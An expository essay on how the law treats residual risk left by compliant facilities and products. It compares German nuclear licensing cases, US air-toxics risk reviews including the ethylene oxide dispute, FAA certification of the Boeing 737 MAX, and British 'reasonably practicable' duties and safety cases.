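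In *Decommissioning and dismantling licence under atomic energy law* (2021), the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) considered the question from the attacker's point of view. An environmental association had challenged a licence to dismantle Isar 1, a Bavarian reactor that shut down in 2011. The work required new areas for temporarily storing low- and medium-level waste, some of them outdoors, and the authority had not examined the risk of a deliberate aircraft crash on them.

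The court accepted the omission because the waste could do relatively little damage and the areas had little symbolic value. An attacker would also have better targets on the same site, including the reactor building, the fuel store and the neighbouring Isar 2 reactor, which was still running. The judges considered it "beyond all practical reason" to suppose that a terrorist would choose the waste.

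They did not extend this to the whole plant. The lower court had classed a crash on any part of Isar 1 as *Restrisiko* because a disused reactor was a poor target. The Federal Administrative Court held that this was a mistake, because a reactor building that still contained fuel remained hazardous and symbolic even if an attack had become less likely. The mistake did not affect the result, since the old operating licence still covered the building and the dismantling licence did not reopen that approval.

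It makes sense to treat the waste and the fuel differently, since *Kalkar* had tied the tolerable probability to the possible harm. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that *Restrisiko* is whatever nobody can reduce further, because a thick concrete hall around the waste would presumably reduce the harm from a crash. The court seems to have meant that the risk was too remote to be worth reducing, which leaves more room for judgment. The argument about better targets will also weaken once the fuel and the reactor building are gone, although the waste will be no more dangerous than before.

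The court's treatment of the old licence shows a limit to dynamic protection. The association argued that reactors of Isar 1's type no longer met modern safety standards. The court replied that this might be true, but nobody was applying to build or operate the plant under those standards. An authority can impose new conditions on an existing licence, and the authority responsible for Unterweser used that procedure from around the end of 2005 to check the effects of an A380 crash. A neighbour who waits for the next licence before raising an old weakness may find that the new licence does not cover it.

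### How far the courts defer

Under German nuclear law, the licensing authority alone is responsible for identifying and assessing risks, and for deciding which to accept. Lawyers call this the *Funktionsvorbehalt*, a reservation of the task to the executive. Courts check whether the authority had enough data and took account of the state of science and technology at the time of its decision. If so, they overturn its view of how cautious to be only when that view is arbitrary. In a judgment on another fuel store, VGH München (2024), the higher administrative court in Bavaria, applied the same limited review to the choice of attack scenarios and to the line between precaution and *Restrisiko*. The authority therefore has wide discretion over where to draw that line, which determines whether it owes the neighbours anything.

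Even so, the Unterweser farmers won their appeal, and the judgment sets several limits to that discretion. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht held that the statute fixes the level of protection, and that courts decide for themselves whether an authority has stayed within its powers. The authority also has to prove that the conditions for the licence were met. The lower court had expected the farmers to convince it that modern anti-tank weapons would release more radioactive material from a cask than the weapons used in tests in 1992. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht held that the farmers only had to make it plausible that the authority's assumptions could be refuted, after which the lower court had to take evidence. The lower court also could not expect them to answer documents that the authority was keeping secret. In the United States, an objector needs a detailed affidavit before seeing the company's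 files.

### Section 7d and "further precaution"

In December 2010 parliament added section 7d to the Atomic Energy Act. The section required operators of power reactors to introduce developed, suitable and appropriate safety measures as science and technology advanced. These measures had to make more than a minor contribution to "further precaution against risks for the public", beyond the precaution section 7(2) already required.

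Several legal scholars suspected the reverse, with some basis in the wording. A 1994 provision on new reactors, which parliament repealed in 2002, had also used the phrase "further precaution" against risks for the public. In 1997 the Bundesverwaltungsgericht interpreted this as measures that reduced *Restrisiko* and that neighbours could not enforce. If officials could now move protection against aircraft out of required precaution and into section 7d, the neighbours would lose their right to sue over it. The operator would owe only what was "appropriate", a standard that leaves room for arguments about cost.

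The government denied any such purpose. In the Unterweser case, the court said that neither section 7d nor its official explanation showed that parliament meant to weaken protection, and it kept to its 2008 position. It did not have to apply the section, because the licence dated from 2003. Germany closed its last power reactors in April 2023, so the section now applies to little, but the stores of spent fuel remain and the case law on them still matters.

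### Whether the category hides a political choice

The objection to "practical reason" is that it makes a decision about how much danger to impose on people who have not agreed to it look like a conclusion any competent expert would reach. The judges in the Unterweser case came close to conceding this when they wrote that, in the end, one can answer for the estimate of risk only politically. Yet it is hard to identify a politician who does. *Kalkar* held that parliament did not have to declare that it accepted the possible risks of the breeder. Parliament left the choice to the executive, and the courts review that choice only lightly.

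The public may not see the reasons either. At Unterweser, the authority's files did not contain its reasons for leaving out the A380. The court said that such wide discretion normally brings stricter duties to record and explain a decision, but it did not consider the missing reasons enough to annul the licence. The authority could give them later, in court.

Defenders of *Restrisiko* reply that no technology could be licensed without it, because somebody can always describe one more way for a reactor, a dam or a chemical plant to fail. In *Kalkar* the Federal Constitutional Court attributed the remaining uncertainty to "the nature of human knowledge", which no statute can change. It also held that new developments may oblige parliament to reconsider its original decision, so voters keep some control. Parliament did so after Fukushima. A statute of July 2011 ended Isar 1's right to generate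 electricity and hastened the closure of the other reactors, and the court found the statute largely constitutional (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2016).

The reply is right that there has to be a line, but it does not settle where to draw it. Hardly anybody would ask a plant to prepare for a meteorite. A deliberate crash is harder to classify, because people who agree on the facts can still reasonably disagree about how much protection is worth having. Parliament can close the whole industry, but that is a blunt way to correct one doubtful classification. It would help if authorities published a list of the risks they had classed as *Restrisiko*, with their reasons. The need for secrecy makes that difficult for terrorist attacks, but not for floods, earthquakes or ageing equipment.

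## A scheduled review of the risk left by air pollution standards

In nuclear law, the risk left by a compliant plant usually comes up again because somebody raises it, such as a neighbour bringing a legal challenge or an engineer with new flood data. Section 112 of the US Clean Air Act, which covers toxic air pollutants, requires a scheduled review. Industry first has to match the emissions of its cleanest plants. Within eight years, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must work out how much risk remains, and tighten the standard if it does not yet give the public an "ample margin of safety". The Act does not specify what EPA may do if it completes this review and then learns that its science was wrong, and the agency has given two opposite answers since 2024.

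### Why a standard based on health stalled

Under the original section 112, passed in 1970, EPA had to list each hazardous air pollutant and set an emission standard that protected public health with an ample margin of safety. But nearly every pollutant it listed caused cancer, and scientists could not identify a harmless dose of a carcinogen, so one could argue that only zero emissions were safe. EPA concluded that a zero standard would end coal and nuclear power, steelmaking, oil refining and the mining of almost any mineral.

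For vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics, EPA looked instead at what industry could achieve. It estimated that uncontrolled plants caused from less than one to 20 cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living around them. In 1976 it required the best available control technology, which would cut emissions by 95%. On those figures, at most about one case a year would remain, but EPA never said whether it considered that safe. It proposed a stricter limit in 1977 to settle a lawsuit, took no final action for more than seven years, and withdrew the proposal in 1985 because no technology could reliably do better.

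NRDC challenged the withdrawal and argued that the law required zero emissions. Judge Bork rejected both sides' positions in the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1987). He wrote that "safe" does not mean free of risk, so EPA did not have to ban every carcinogen. But the agency could not use the best available technology as a substitute for deciding what was safe. At oral argument, EPA's lawyer had said that if a pollutant was known to cause harm at 100 parts per million, the agency could set the limit at 99, where it would almost certainly still harm people, provided that was the lowest feasible level and going lower would cost far too much.

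The court required EPA to first decide what level of risk was acceptable, based only on health and not on cost or feasibility. EPA could then set a stricter limit to provide the ample margin of safety, and could consider cost and technology in doing so. American nuclear law makes a similar distinction between adequate protection and any protection beyond it.

### The benzene benchmarks

EPA attached numbers to the two steps in a 1989 rule on benzene, another carcinogen. Under that rule, as the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2008) summarises it, nobody should face an extra lifetime cancer risk above 100 in a million, and as many people as possible should face no more than 1 in a million. EPA treats the first figure as a presumptive limit on acceptable risk and the second as a goal. According to BNA Daily Environment Report's *Residual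 Risk Standards* (2005), the benzene storage standard left more than 99% of people within 50 km with a risk of 1 in a million or less.

The two benchmarks deal with different concerns. If *n* people each face an extra lifetime risk *r*, the expected number of extra cancers is found by adding up the groups:

$$E = n_1 r_1 + n_2 r_2 + \dots$$

Suppose 500 people live beside a plant at a risk of 100 in a million, and two million live further away at 1 in a million. The expected number of cancers is 0.05 in the first group and 2 in the second. The limit of 100 in a million protects the people beside the plant from bearing an unfair share of the risk, but it barely affects the total, because most of the expected cancers are in the larger group, which already meets the goal.

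EPA's upper benchmark is close to the NRC's safety goal for cancer, which comes to about 140 in a million over 70 years. EPA's test is stricter in one respect, because it applies to the most exposed person, while the NRC's applies to the average risk among people within ten miles.

### Technology first, risk second

By 1990 EPA had listed only eight hazardous air pollutants and set standards for seven. The D.C. Circuit blamed the slow pace on unrealistic deadlines and scientific uncertainty about which substances were dangerous. In response, Congress listed 191 substances itself and told EPA to base its first standards on the emission levels that well-performing plants were already achieving, so that emissions could fall before scientists agreed on the risks.

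The new process applies to each category of industrial plant, mainly to "major" sources, which could emit at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of several:

1. EPA sets a standard that reflects the "maximum achievable control technology". For a new plant, it must be at least as strict as the control achieved by the best similar plant. For existing plants, it must at least match the average of the best-performing 12%. EPA may not consider cost in setting this minimum, known as the *floor*, but it may when deciding whether to go further.
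2. Within eight years of setting that standard, EPA reviews the remaining risk and adds further limits if an ample margin of safety requires them. If the most exposed person still faces a cancer risk of 1 in a million or more, EPA must issue standards under this step.
3. At least every eight years, EPA also reviews the standards in light of new practices and control technologies, and revises them "as necessary".

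Suppose a category has 50 existing plants. The best 12% are six plants, and if these remove 97% of a pollutant on average, every plant must remove at least 97%. The calculation does not account for how toxic the remaining 3% is or how many people breathe it, so a plant in a desert and one beside a school must meet the same standard. If an industry's best plants control pollution poorly, its minimum standard will be weak. Compliance with the first standard therefore shows only that a plant does at least as well as the average of the best plants in its category. The second step assesses whether that is good enough.

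Unlike the regulator at Maine Yankee, EPA has to examine the adequacy of its own rule even if nobody complains.

### A review that changed nothing

The 2008 decision concerned 238 facilities that made or used synthetic organic chemicals, the raw materials for plastics, rubber and detergents. EPA had set their technology standard in 1994. In its 2006 review, the agency found that some people still faced cancer risks above 1 in a million, but nobody faced a risk above 100 in a million. It considered a somewhat stricter standard but readopted the old one.

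NRDC and a Louisiana environmental group argued that, once the risk exceeded 1 in a million, EPA had to bring it down to that level. The D.C. Circuit disagreed. Under the statute, a risk above 1 in a million obliges EPA to "promulgate standards", but those standards only have to provide an ample margin of safety. Congress had rejected a Senate version that set a fixed limit for carcinogens. It had also incorporated the 1989 benzene interpretation into the Act by reference, which allowed EPA to consider cost at the second step. The court called the provision a "deliberately ambiguous compromise" and held that EPA could meet it by readopting the existing standard.

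The challengers objected that this made the trigger almost meaningless. The court replied that a compulsory rulemaking was "not a trivial obligation" and compared it to the procedural duties in NEPA. The comparison slightly understates what section 112 requires, because EPA must still be able to conclude that the margin of safety is ample.

EPA's evidence in 2006 that risks stayed within 100 in a million was fairly thin. It relied on 1999 emissions data that the industry's trade association had collected by questionnaire, and only 44% of facilities had responded. Two of those had estimated risks of exactly 100 in a million, so even a slight underestimate would mean that they exceeded the limit. EPA said it had filled gaps with cautious assumptions and that a separate national database gave similar maximum risks. The judges accepted this because they asked only whether the agency had acted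 reasonably, "not whether it has acted flawlessly".

### Ethylene oxide

Ethylene oxide gas sterilises about half of all American medical devices, including many that heat or steam would ruin. Long exposure can cause breast cancer and cancers of the white blood cells. About 90 commercial plants use it, and many of them are near homes.

EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026), a proposal published in March, sets out the history of the standards for sterilisation plants. The agency issued the first standards in 1994, covering three kinds of vent. One kind clears gas from the sterilisation chamber before unloading, and in the late 1990s several plants exploded while burning off that gas. EPA removed the standard for that vent in 2001, so until 2024 a plant could comply fully with the national standard without controlling the vent's emissions.

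EPA completed its review of the remaining risk in 2006. It found the highest individual cancer risk acceptable and the margin of safety ample, and concluded that further controls would achieve little "at a very high cost". It based the risk estimate on a Californian figure for the gas's potency, which built on an EPA assessment from 1985. EPA was already working on a new assessment, so it knew the figure might change.

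That assessment appeared in December 2016. Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Ethylene Oxide Quick Take* (2026) gives the result: the new estimate of the cancer risk per unit of exposure was about 60 times the value EPA had used in 2006. At low doses, EPA's estimate of a person's risk *R* is roughly the potency *q* of the gas multiplied by the person's lifetime exposure *x*:

$$R = q \times x$$

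If *q* rises by a factor of 60 and nothing else changes, so does *R*. Where a plant's neighbours had faced an estimated risk of 10 in a million, the new estimate is 600 in a million. Any plant above about 1.7 in a million on the old estimate would exceed 100 in a million on the new one. The estimates rose even though no plant had broken a rule or released more gas. This is the kind of scientific error Bazelon feared at Maine Yankee, and it affected every plant in the category at once.

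Associated Press' *EPA moves to weaken pollution limits on chemical* (2026) reports that in 2022 EPA named 23 sterilisers that posed a risk to people nearby. Environmental groups sued that year because the technology review, due every eight years, was late, and the agency agreed to finish it by March 2024. The agreement did not cover risk, but EPA decided to do a second risk review too, using the 2016 figure.

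The resulting April 2024 rule aimed to cut emissions by about 90%. It set technology standards for sources that had none, including the unloading vent and leaks into the building's air. It also added stricter, risk-based limits for plants that used more of the gas, such as a requirement that those using at least 30 tons a year remove 99.99% of it from their main sterilisation vents. Most plants also had to monitor their emissions continuously. Truthdig's *Trump EPA Moves to Repeal Regulation of Cancer-Linked Chemical Ethylene Oxide* reports that seven of the 88 plants already met the standards when EPA adopted them, so the controls were feasible for at least some of the industry.

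### Whether EPA may review the risk twice

In 2024 EPA accepted that section 112 requires only one risk review but concluded that nothing in it prevented another. In March 2025, under a new administration, the agency announced that it would reconsider. A year later it proposed to repeal the risk-based limits, arguing that it had never had the authority to set them.

EPA's main argument is that Congress meant the risk review to happen once, because the statute requires a technology review at least every eight years but a risk review only within eight years of the first standard. The agency adds that companies need to know when a review is final, and that the 2024 interpretation gave no criteria for reopening one. EPA now holds that it can address new evidence of harm through the technology review, where it may accept higher costs per ton for very dangerous pollutants.

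The contrast is good evidence that EPA has no duty to repeat the risk review, but weaker evidence that it has no power to do so. Agencies can ordinarily revise their own rules, and EPA relies on that principle to repeal the 2024 limits. The eight-year deadline doesn't establish that EPA lacks the power either, because the first review came more than 11 years after the 1994 standard and EPA does not suggest that the lateness made it invalid.

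EPA's own statements from 2006 also weaken its case. Commenters had asked the agency to allow for foreseeable changes, such as new homes closer to a plant. It declined, partly because it could "revisit (and revise, if necessary) any rulemaking" if the evidence justified it. EPA now says it meant its power to revise standards in the technology review. But new homes are not a development in technology, and the 2006 notice cited a different section of the Act, on EPA's general rulemaking powers. If EPA can review the risk only once, it should have left a larger margin for what it did not know.

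The technology review is also a poor replacement because EPA may consider cost throughout it. A cancer risk well above 100 in a million could therefore remain because controls were too expensive. The 1987 decision ruled out that reasoning for the first risk review. Companies have a fair complaint about unpredictability, but a published test for reopening a review would address much of it.

EPA has a second, scientific ground for repeal. In a 2019 memorandum, it calculated that using a different statistical model and a central estimate instead of a cautious upper one could together lower the 2016 figure by up to a factor of five. The result would still be about 12 times the value used in 2006, and the plant at 10 in a million would be at 120 in a million. Texas regulators had produced a less strict figure, but in 2024 the D.C. Circuit upheld EPA's decision to reject it in a rule for chemical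 plants. EPA says newer studies may change the estimate again. That is true, but it fits poorly with EPA's claim that the law allows only one review of the risk. A one-time review would also stop the agency from relaxing a risk-based limit when new evidence shows that a pollutant is less harmful than previously thought.

The proposal would keep many of the 2024 technology standards but considerably loosen the requirements for aeration rooms at large plants, where products sit after sterilisation while leftover gas escapes from them. Plants using at least 30 tons of the gas a year would have to remove 99.6% of it from the room's vent, down from 99.9%. Eight pounds could then escape from every ton (2,000 pounds) that reaches the control equipment, instead of two. Plants could also replace continuous emissions monitoring with annual tests and checks on how their control equipment is running.

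The Los Angeles Times reports in *Federal EPA moves to roll back recent limits on ethylene oxide* (2026) that the EPA expects companies to save about $630 million over 20 years. The agency also argues that the 2024 rule threatens the supply of sterile equipment, which is a serious concern if plants would close. Supporters of the rule say companies could have complied with existing technology. The Environmental Protection Network argues in its May 2026 comments, *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants*, that weaker standards would raise cancer risks for 14 million people living near the plants.

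In July 2025 President Trump exempted certain sterilisers from the 2024 rule for two years beyond its deadlines, which fell in 2026 and 2027. Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* counts 41 exempted plants, which must still meet the older standards that EPA had found inadequate. Community and environmental groups have sued over the exemptions. Separate challenges to the 2024 rule, from the industry and from environmental groups, were on hold when EPA published its proposal. In June 2026 EPA still listed no final version of the proposal.

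The dispute also affects the chemical makers from the 2008 case. In May 2024, EPA carried out a second risk review for that industry too and imposed new limits. Gardiner (2026), in *A hard-won rule to cut chemical plant pollution is being unraveled*, reports that the administration has since exempted scores of facilities and is rewriting the rule. In 2008, the D.C. Circuit only had to find EPA's reading of the statute reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, so if either dispute reaches judgment, judges will have to decide for themselves whether Congress meant EPA to review the risk only once.

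## General safety duties that apply on top of the rules

Section 112 requires EPA to conduct one specific review by a deadline, so lawyers can argue about whether the agency may repeat it. Some safety laws instead add a general test to the detailed rules, and that test applies indefinitely. Under American aviation law, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that nothing about an aircraft makes it unsafe. British workplace law requires employers to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX under the American test, and two of the planes crashed within five months of each other. The British test is stricter, and its critics say it makes some projects absurdly expensive.

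### Two findings for every aircraft

The FAA approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. Under section 21.21 of its regulations (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), it must first find that the design meets the airworthiness requirements, or that other factors compensate for any it misses by providing "an equivalent level of safety". It must also find that no feature or characteristic makes the aircraft unsafe for the category in which the manufacturer wants it certified.

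The FAA can therefore certify a design that misses a requirement, and it can refuse one that meets them all. The same unsafe-feature test appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), from when Boeing was developing the MAX.

### What the FAA approved

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017 as a variant of an aircraft it had approved in 1967. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

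After the crashes, the FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to examine the certification. The panel's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) explains that the MAX was reviewed as a new version of an older aircraft. Under the Changed Product Rule, Boeing had to show only that the changes, and the areas they affected, met the applicable standards. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous model and the changes did not affect them, so they fell outside the review. The rule did not require Boeing to assess how these old sensors could now affect a new system.

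Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds, then extended it to low speeds after flight tests showed unacceptable behaviour near a stall. Boeing did not update its system safety assessment, because it considered high speed the critical case. The panel found no documented safety analysis of the later versions of the software, including the one the FAA certified.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The same aircraft had nearly crashed the day before, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log. On 10 March 2019, a faulty reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people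 on board.

### The four-second pilot

Boeing's main protection against an MCAS malfunction was the crew. It assumed that a pilot would recognise the problem within one second and respond within another three. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so by then it would have moved

$$0.27 \times 4 \approx 1.1 \text{ degrees}$$

Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct that. A pilot who took nine seconds would face about 2.4 degrees. Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because it expected the crew to return the stabiliser to its proper position each time.

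The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test flights. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported it, and traced the three-second part to guidance from 1968, when crews constantly watched the autopilot. A test pilot knows which fault is coming and what to do, whereas an airline pilot on a routine flight does not. NASA researchers had found that working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. The FAA's guidance was also flawed because it required manufacturers to justify an assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second. Any manufacturer could therefore use the one-second figure without showing that it suited the fault in question.

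Boeing had evidence against the assumption. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, reports that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but did not tell the FAA, the airlines or their pilots.

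### Whether the MAX complied

Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the MAX had met the regulations. A draft FAA review of MCAS from February 2019 found no non-compliance, and Boeing wrote the same to the agency on 1 March. The Ethiopian Airlines crash happened nine days later. The House committee's staff took the claim at face value and concluded that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in under five months, the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed".

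The Joint Authorities Technical Review was less sure that the aircraft had complied. Boeing had scattered its description of MCAS across so many documents that the panel found it difficult to tell whether compliance "was fully demonstrated". The panel also asked the FAA to re-examine the MAX against specific rules on stalling, the autopilot and the flight manual. For example, Boeing had tested the aircraft's behaviour with the stabiliser out of position using the ordinary electric trim rate of 0.2 degrees a second, although MCAS could move the stabiliser faster. In three seconds, the stabiliser moves 0.6 degrees at the ordinary rate and about 0.8 degrees at the MCAS rate.

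The MAX is a less clear example of a compliant but dangerous product than people often assume, because better enforcement of the existing rules might have caught some of its faults. But the panel's chairman, Christopher Hart, wrote in his covering letter that as systems grow more complex, rules will not anticipate every scenario, and that compliance "does not necessarily ensure safety".

The second finding in section 21.21 is meant for that situation, but the panel's long list of relevant regulations omits the section. The FAA also knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether it made the aircraft unsafe. It had handed much of the work to a unit of about 1,500 people inside Boeing who acted on its behalf, while the FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, of whom 24 were engineers. The FAA at first kept safety documents on MCAS for itself but later delegated them too. Boeing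 had also removed MCAS from the draft operating manual, so the FAA group that assessed pilot training did not fully understand it. The panel believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which is mostly meant to get better information to the FAA. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about an aircraft's systems, according to a summary from Senator Cantwell's office. The Act also authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep technical experts. AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"* reports that safety assessments of flight controls must now consider realistic pilot responses, for new variants as well as new aircraft. The Act allows civil penalties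 against supervisors who put undue pressure on employees doing the FAA's work. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who responded said they had experienced such pressure.

The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* adds that the FAA must extensively change its system of delegation. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's summary of the law, *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020), says that manufacturers must also adopt safety management systems, which are company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks. As with any management-based rule, compliance does not prove that the procedures work. An expert panel set up under the Act examined the system that Boeing had already adopted voluntarily, and reported in February 2024 that the procedures confused employees and that senior managers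 and other staff had different views of the company's safety culture.

Congress did not change the general test. In February 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations still required the FAA, in the same words as before the crashes, to find that no feature makes an aircraft unsafe.

### So far as is reasonably practicable

Boeing had the information about the ten-second response, which is a good argument for placing the general duty on the company that creates the risk. Britain does this for almost every workplace. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, employers must ensure the safety of their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and must protect other people from the risks of their work to the same standard. Breach is a crime even if nobody gets hurt. If prosecutors allege that an employer could have done more, the employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably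 practicable.

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A miner died when part of an underground roadway fell on him, and his widow sued. The Coal Board argued that it could not afford to shore up every roadway in every mine. The Court of Appeal rejected this comparison because only some roadways needed support. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The owner must make this assessment before an accident happens.

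In most respects this is the individual weighing that the Maine Yankee opponents wanted, except that the operator does it and gives extra weight to safety.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace regulator, has added numerical guidance. It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers in all but exceptional circumstances. For members of the public who have the risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000. A risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable" for either group. Between these levels, a risk is tolerable only if the employer has reduced it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Inspectors don't usually press for further reductions below 1 in a million, but the legal duty still applies, so an employer who knows of a cheap improvement should make it.

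### What counts as gross disproportion

Suppose an explosion at a chemical works would kill ten workers, the yearly chance of one is 1 in 5,000, and the works will run for another 25 years. Each worker's risk is in the tolerable range. The expected number of deaths is

$$10 \times \frac{1}{5{,}000} \times 25 = 0.05$$

If preventing a death is worth £2 million, roughly what British government departments have used, removing the risk is worth £100,000. A blast wall that would save all ten workers costs £400,000. Leaving aside injuries and damage to the works, an ordinary cost-benefit test rejects the wall, as the American backfit rule would for a reactor. The British employer may refuse to build it only if the cost *C* exceeds the benefit *B* by more than some factor *k*:

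$$C > k \times B$$

If *k* is 3, the employer has to spend up to £300,000 and can leave the wall out, but if *k* is 5, the limit rises to £500,000 and the employer must build it. Neither Parliament nor the courts have fixed *k*. HSE's guidance suggests that it should rise with the level of risk and is unlikely to exceed 10. An employer can therefore do the calculation honestly and still not know whether the result is lawful.

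### Good practice, and the challenge from Brussels

Few employers do such a calculation, because HSE tells them to begin with "relevant good practice", meaning the precautions in codes, standards and guidance that HSE recognises as satisfying the law for a given hazard. A small workshop that guards its machines in the recognised way has normally done enough. Some codes, known as approved codes, have special legal force. If an employer has ignored one, a criminal court must find a breach unless the employer shows that it complied with the law some other way. Following good practice therefore creates a presumption that the employer has complied, but that presumption can expire as good practice improves, and some hazards may be too unusual for any code to cover.

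The Supreme Court considered how long employers may rely on an official code in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011). Workers in English knitting factories had lost some of their hearing at noise levels between 85 and 90 decibels. A 1972 code of practice had set the limit at 90, although experts knew that lower levels would harm some people. By three votes to two, the court held that ordinary employers could rely on the code until the late 1980s, but that two larger companies had to act several years earlier because they understood the risk better.

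The European Commission argued that the British test was too lenient. A 1989 directive requires employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work", with an exception for unforeseeable or exceptional events. The Commission said Britain had added another exception, for precautions that cost too much. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-127/05, 2007), the EU's Court of Justice dismissed the case. It held that the directive did not make employers liable regardless of fault, and that the Commission had failed to prove that the British wording fell short of the directive. The British test survived mainly because of that lack of proof, and the court did not rule that weighing safety against cost is always acceptable.

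### The safety case

For the most dangerous sites, a general duty is of little use if the regulator sees the operator's reasoning only after an accident. A safety case sets out that reasoning in advance, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The operator identifies the major hazards, estimates how likely and how severe they are, describes the controls, and explains why further measures would not be reasonably practicable. The regulator then tests the argument, whereas an inspector working from a rulebook would look for prescribed equipment. Some researchers now propose safety cases for AI models.

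British nuclear and chemical sites already used versions of this when the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. A maintenance crew had removed a safety valve from a pump, and the night shift, unaware of this, started the pump. Gas escaped and ignited. Many of the men died from smoke in the accommodation block while waiting for an evacuation that nobody organised. Government inspectors had visited the platform weeks earlier without noticing how badly the system for handing over unfinished maintenance worked.

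Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that the offshore rules prescribed too many particular solutions and did too little to make operators examine the whole platform. He recommended that every installation have a safety case, including an assessment of how its crew would survive a fire and escape. Regulations made in 1992 required this and made it illegal to run a platform without a safety case that HSE had accepted. The British sector has not had a platform disaster on that scale since, but such disasters are rare enough that this is only modest evidence that the change worked.

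A safety case can also become paperwork that people produce only because they have to. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. BAE Systems had recently completed the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the *Nimrod Review* (2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". About 40% of the hazards were still open when BAE Systems presented its work as finished, and about 30% had no risk classification.

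Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years. The people writing the safety case already believed its conclusion, so it became a paper exercise. The design faults were decades old, so a careful review would have had a good chance of finding the danger. He proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases" and making them shorter, so that the people who operated the equipment would read and use them. A new name seems unlikely to achieve much by itself, but it at least makes the writers' stated task to look for danger rather than prove safety.

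### The complaint about cost

An open-ended duty gives companies and regulators a reason to keep adding precautions. A company that does too little risks delay or prosecution, and an inspector who asks for too little may take the blame for an accident, but neither faces prosecution for wasting money. EDF, which is building the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant in Somerset, said in 2024 that it had made 7,000 changes to the original French design to satisfy British regulations, and that these required 35% more steel and 25% more concrete.

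The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, set up by the British government and led by the economist John Fingleton, made this complaint at length in its *Nuclear Regulatory Review* of November 2025. It described Britain as the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear power stations and partly blamed a culture that avoided risk at almost any cost. Its 47 recommendations included a single lead regulator for nuclear projects and clearer guidance on which risks are tolerable and when a further precaution is disproportionate. Two days after publication, the government accepted the recommendations in principle, promised a full plan within three months and aimed to carry out the changes within two years.

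Defenders of the duty can answer that *Edwards* already allows an operator to refuse a grossly disproportionate measure, so companies and inspectors who add precaution after precaution against a risk of 1 in 10 million are misapplying the law. Some of the evidence also concerns other laws. The review's best-known example, about £700 million for protecting fish at Hinkley Point C, comes from environmental regulation. EDF's count of design changes doesn't show how many of them safety law required, or how many were worthwhile.

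That answer is legally sound, but in practice a limit doesn't restrain costs much if operators are afraid to rely on it. The uncertainty over *k* makes this worse. The owner of the chemical works may build the £400,000 wall because a prosecution would cost more. Publishing a factor for each band of risk would let the owner refuse with some confidence, while still requiring more than an ordinary cost-benefit test does. A fixed exemption for all risks below 1 in a million would save more money, but it would also excuse an operator who knew of a £500 repair and chose not to make it.

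## The argument that compliance is enough

Under an open-ended duty, companies complain, they never know when they have done enough. Compliance gives them an answer, and some people think a licensing authority should check that an applicant meets the rules and then stop. They don't have to believe that whatever meets the rules is safe. Their best argument is about who should weigh the remaining risk, and it has four premises:

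1. The people who wrote the rule have already weighed the risk it leaves.
2. Their weighing covers the plant or product that now needs a licence.
3. Weighing the risk again costs time, makes decisions less predictable, treats similar applicants differently and seldom changes the result.
4. If the rule missed something, the rule-maker will revise it or the company will have to pay for the harm.

If these claims are true, an official who looks beyond compliance spends public money and makes licensing worse. The claims are true of many ordinary products but harder to defend for reactors and chemical plants.

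### Whether anyone weighed the risk

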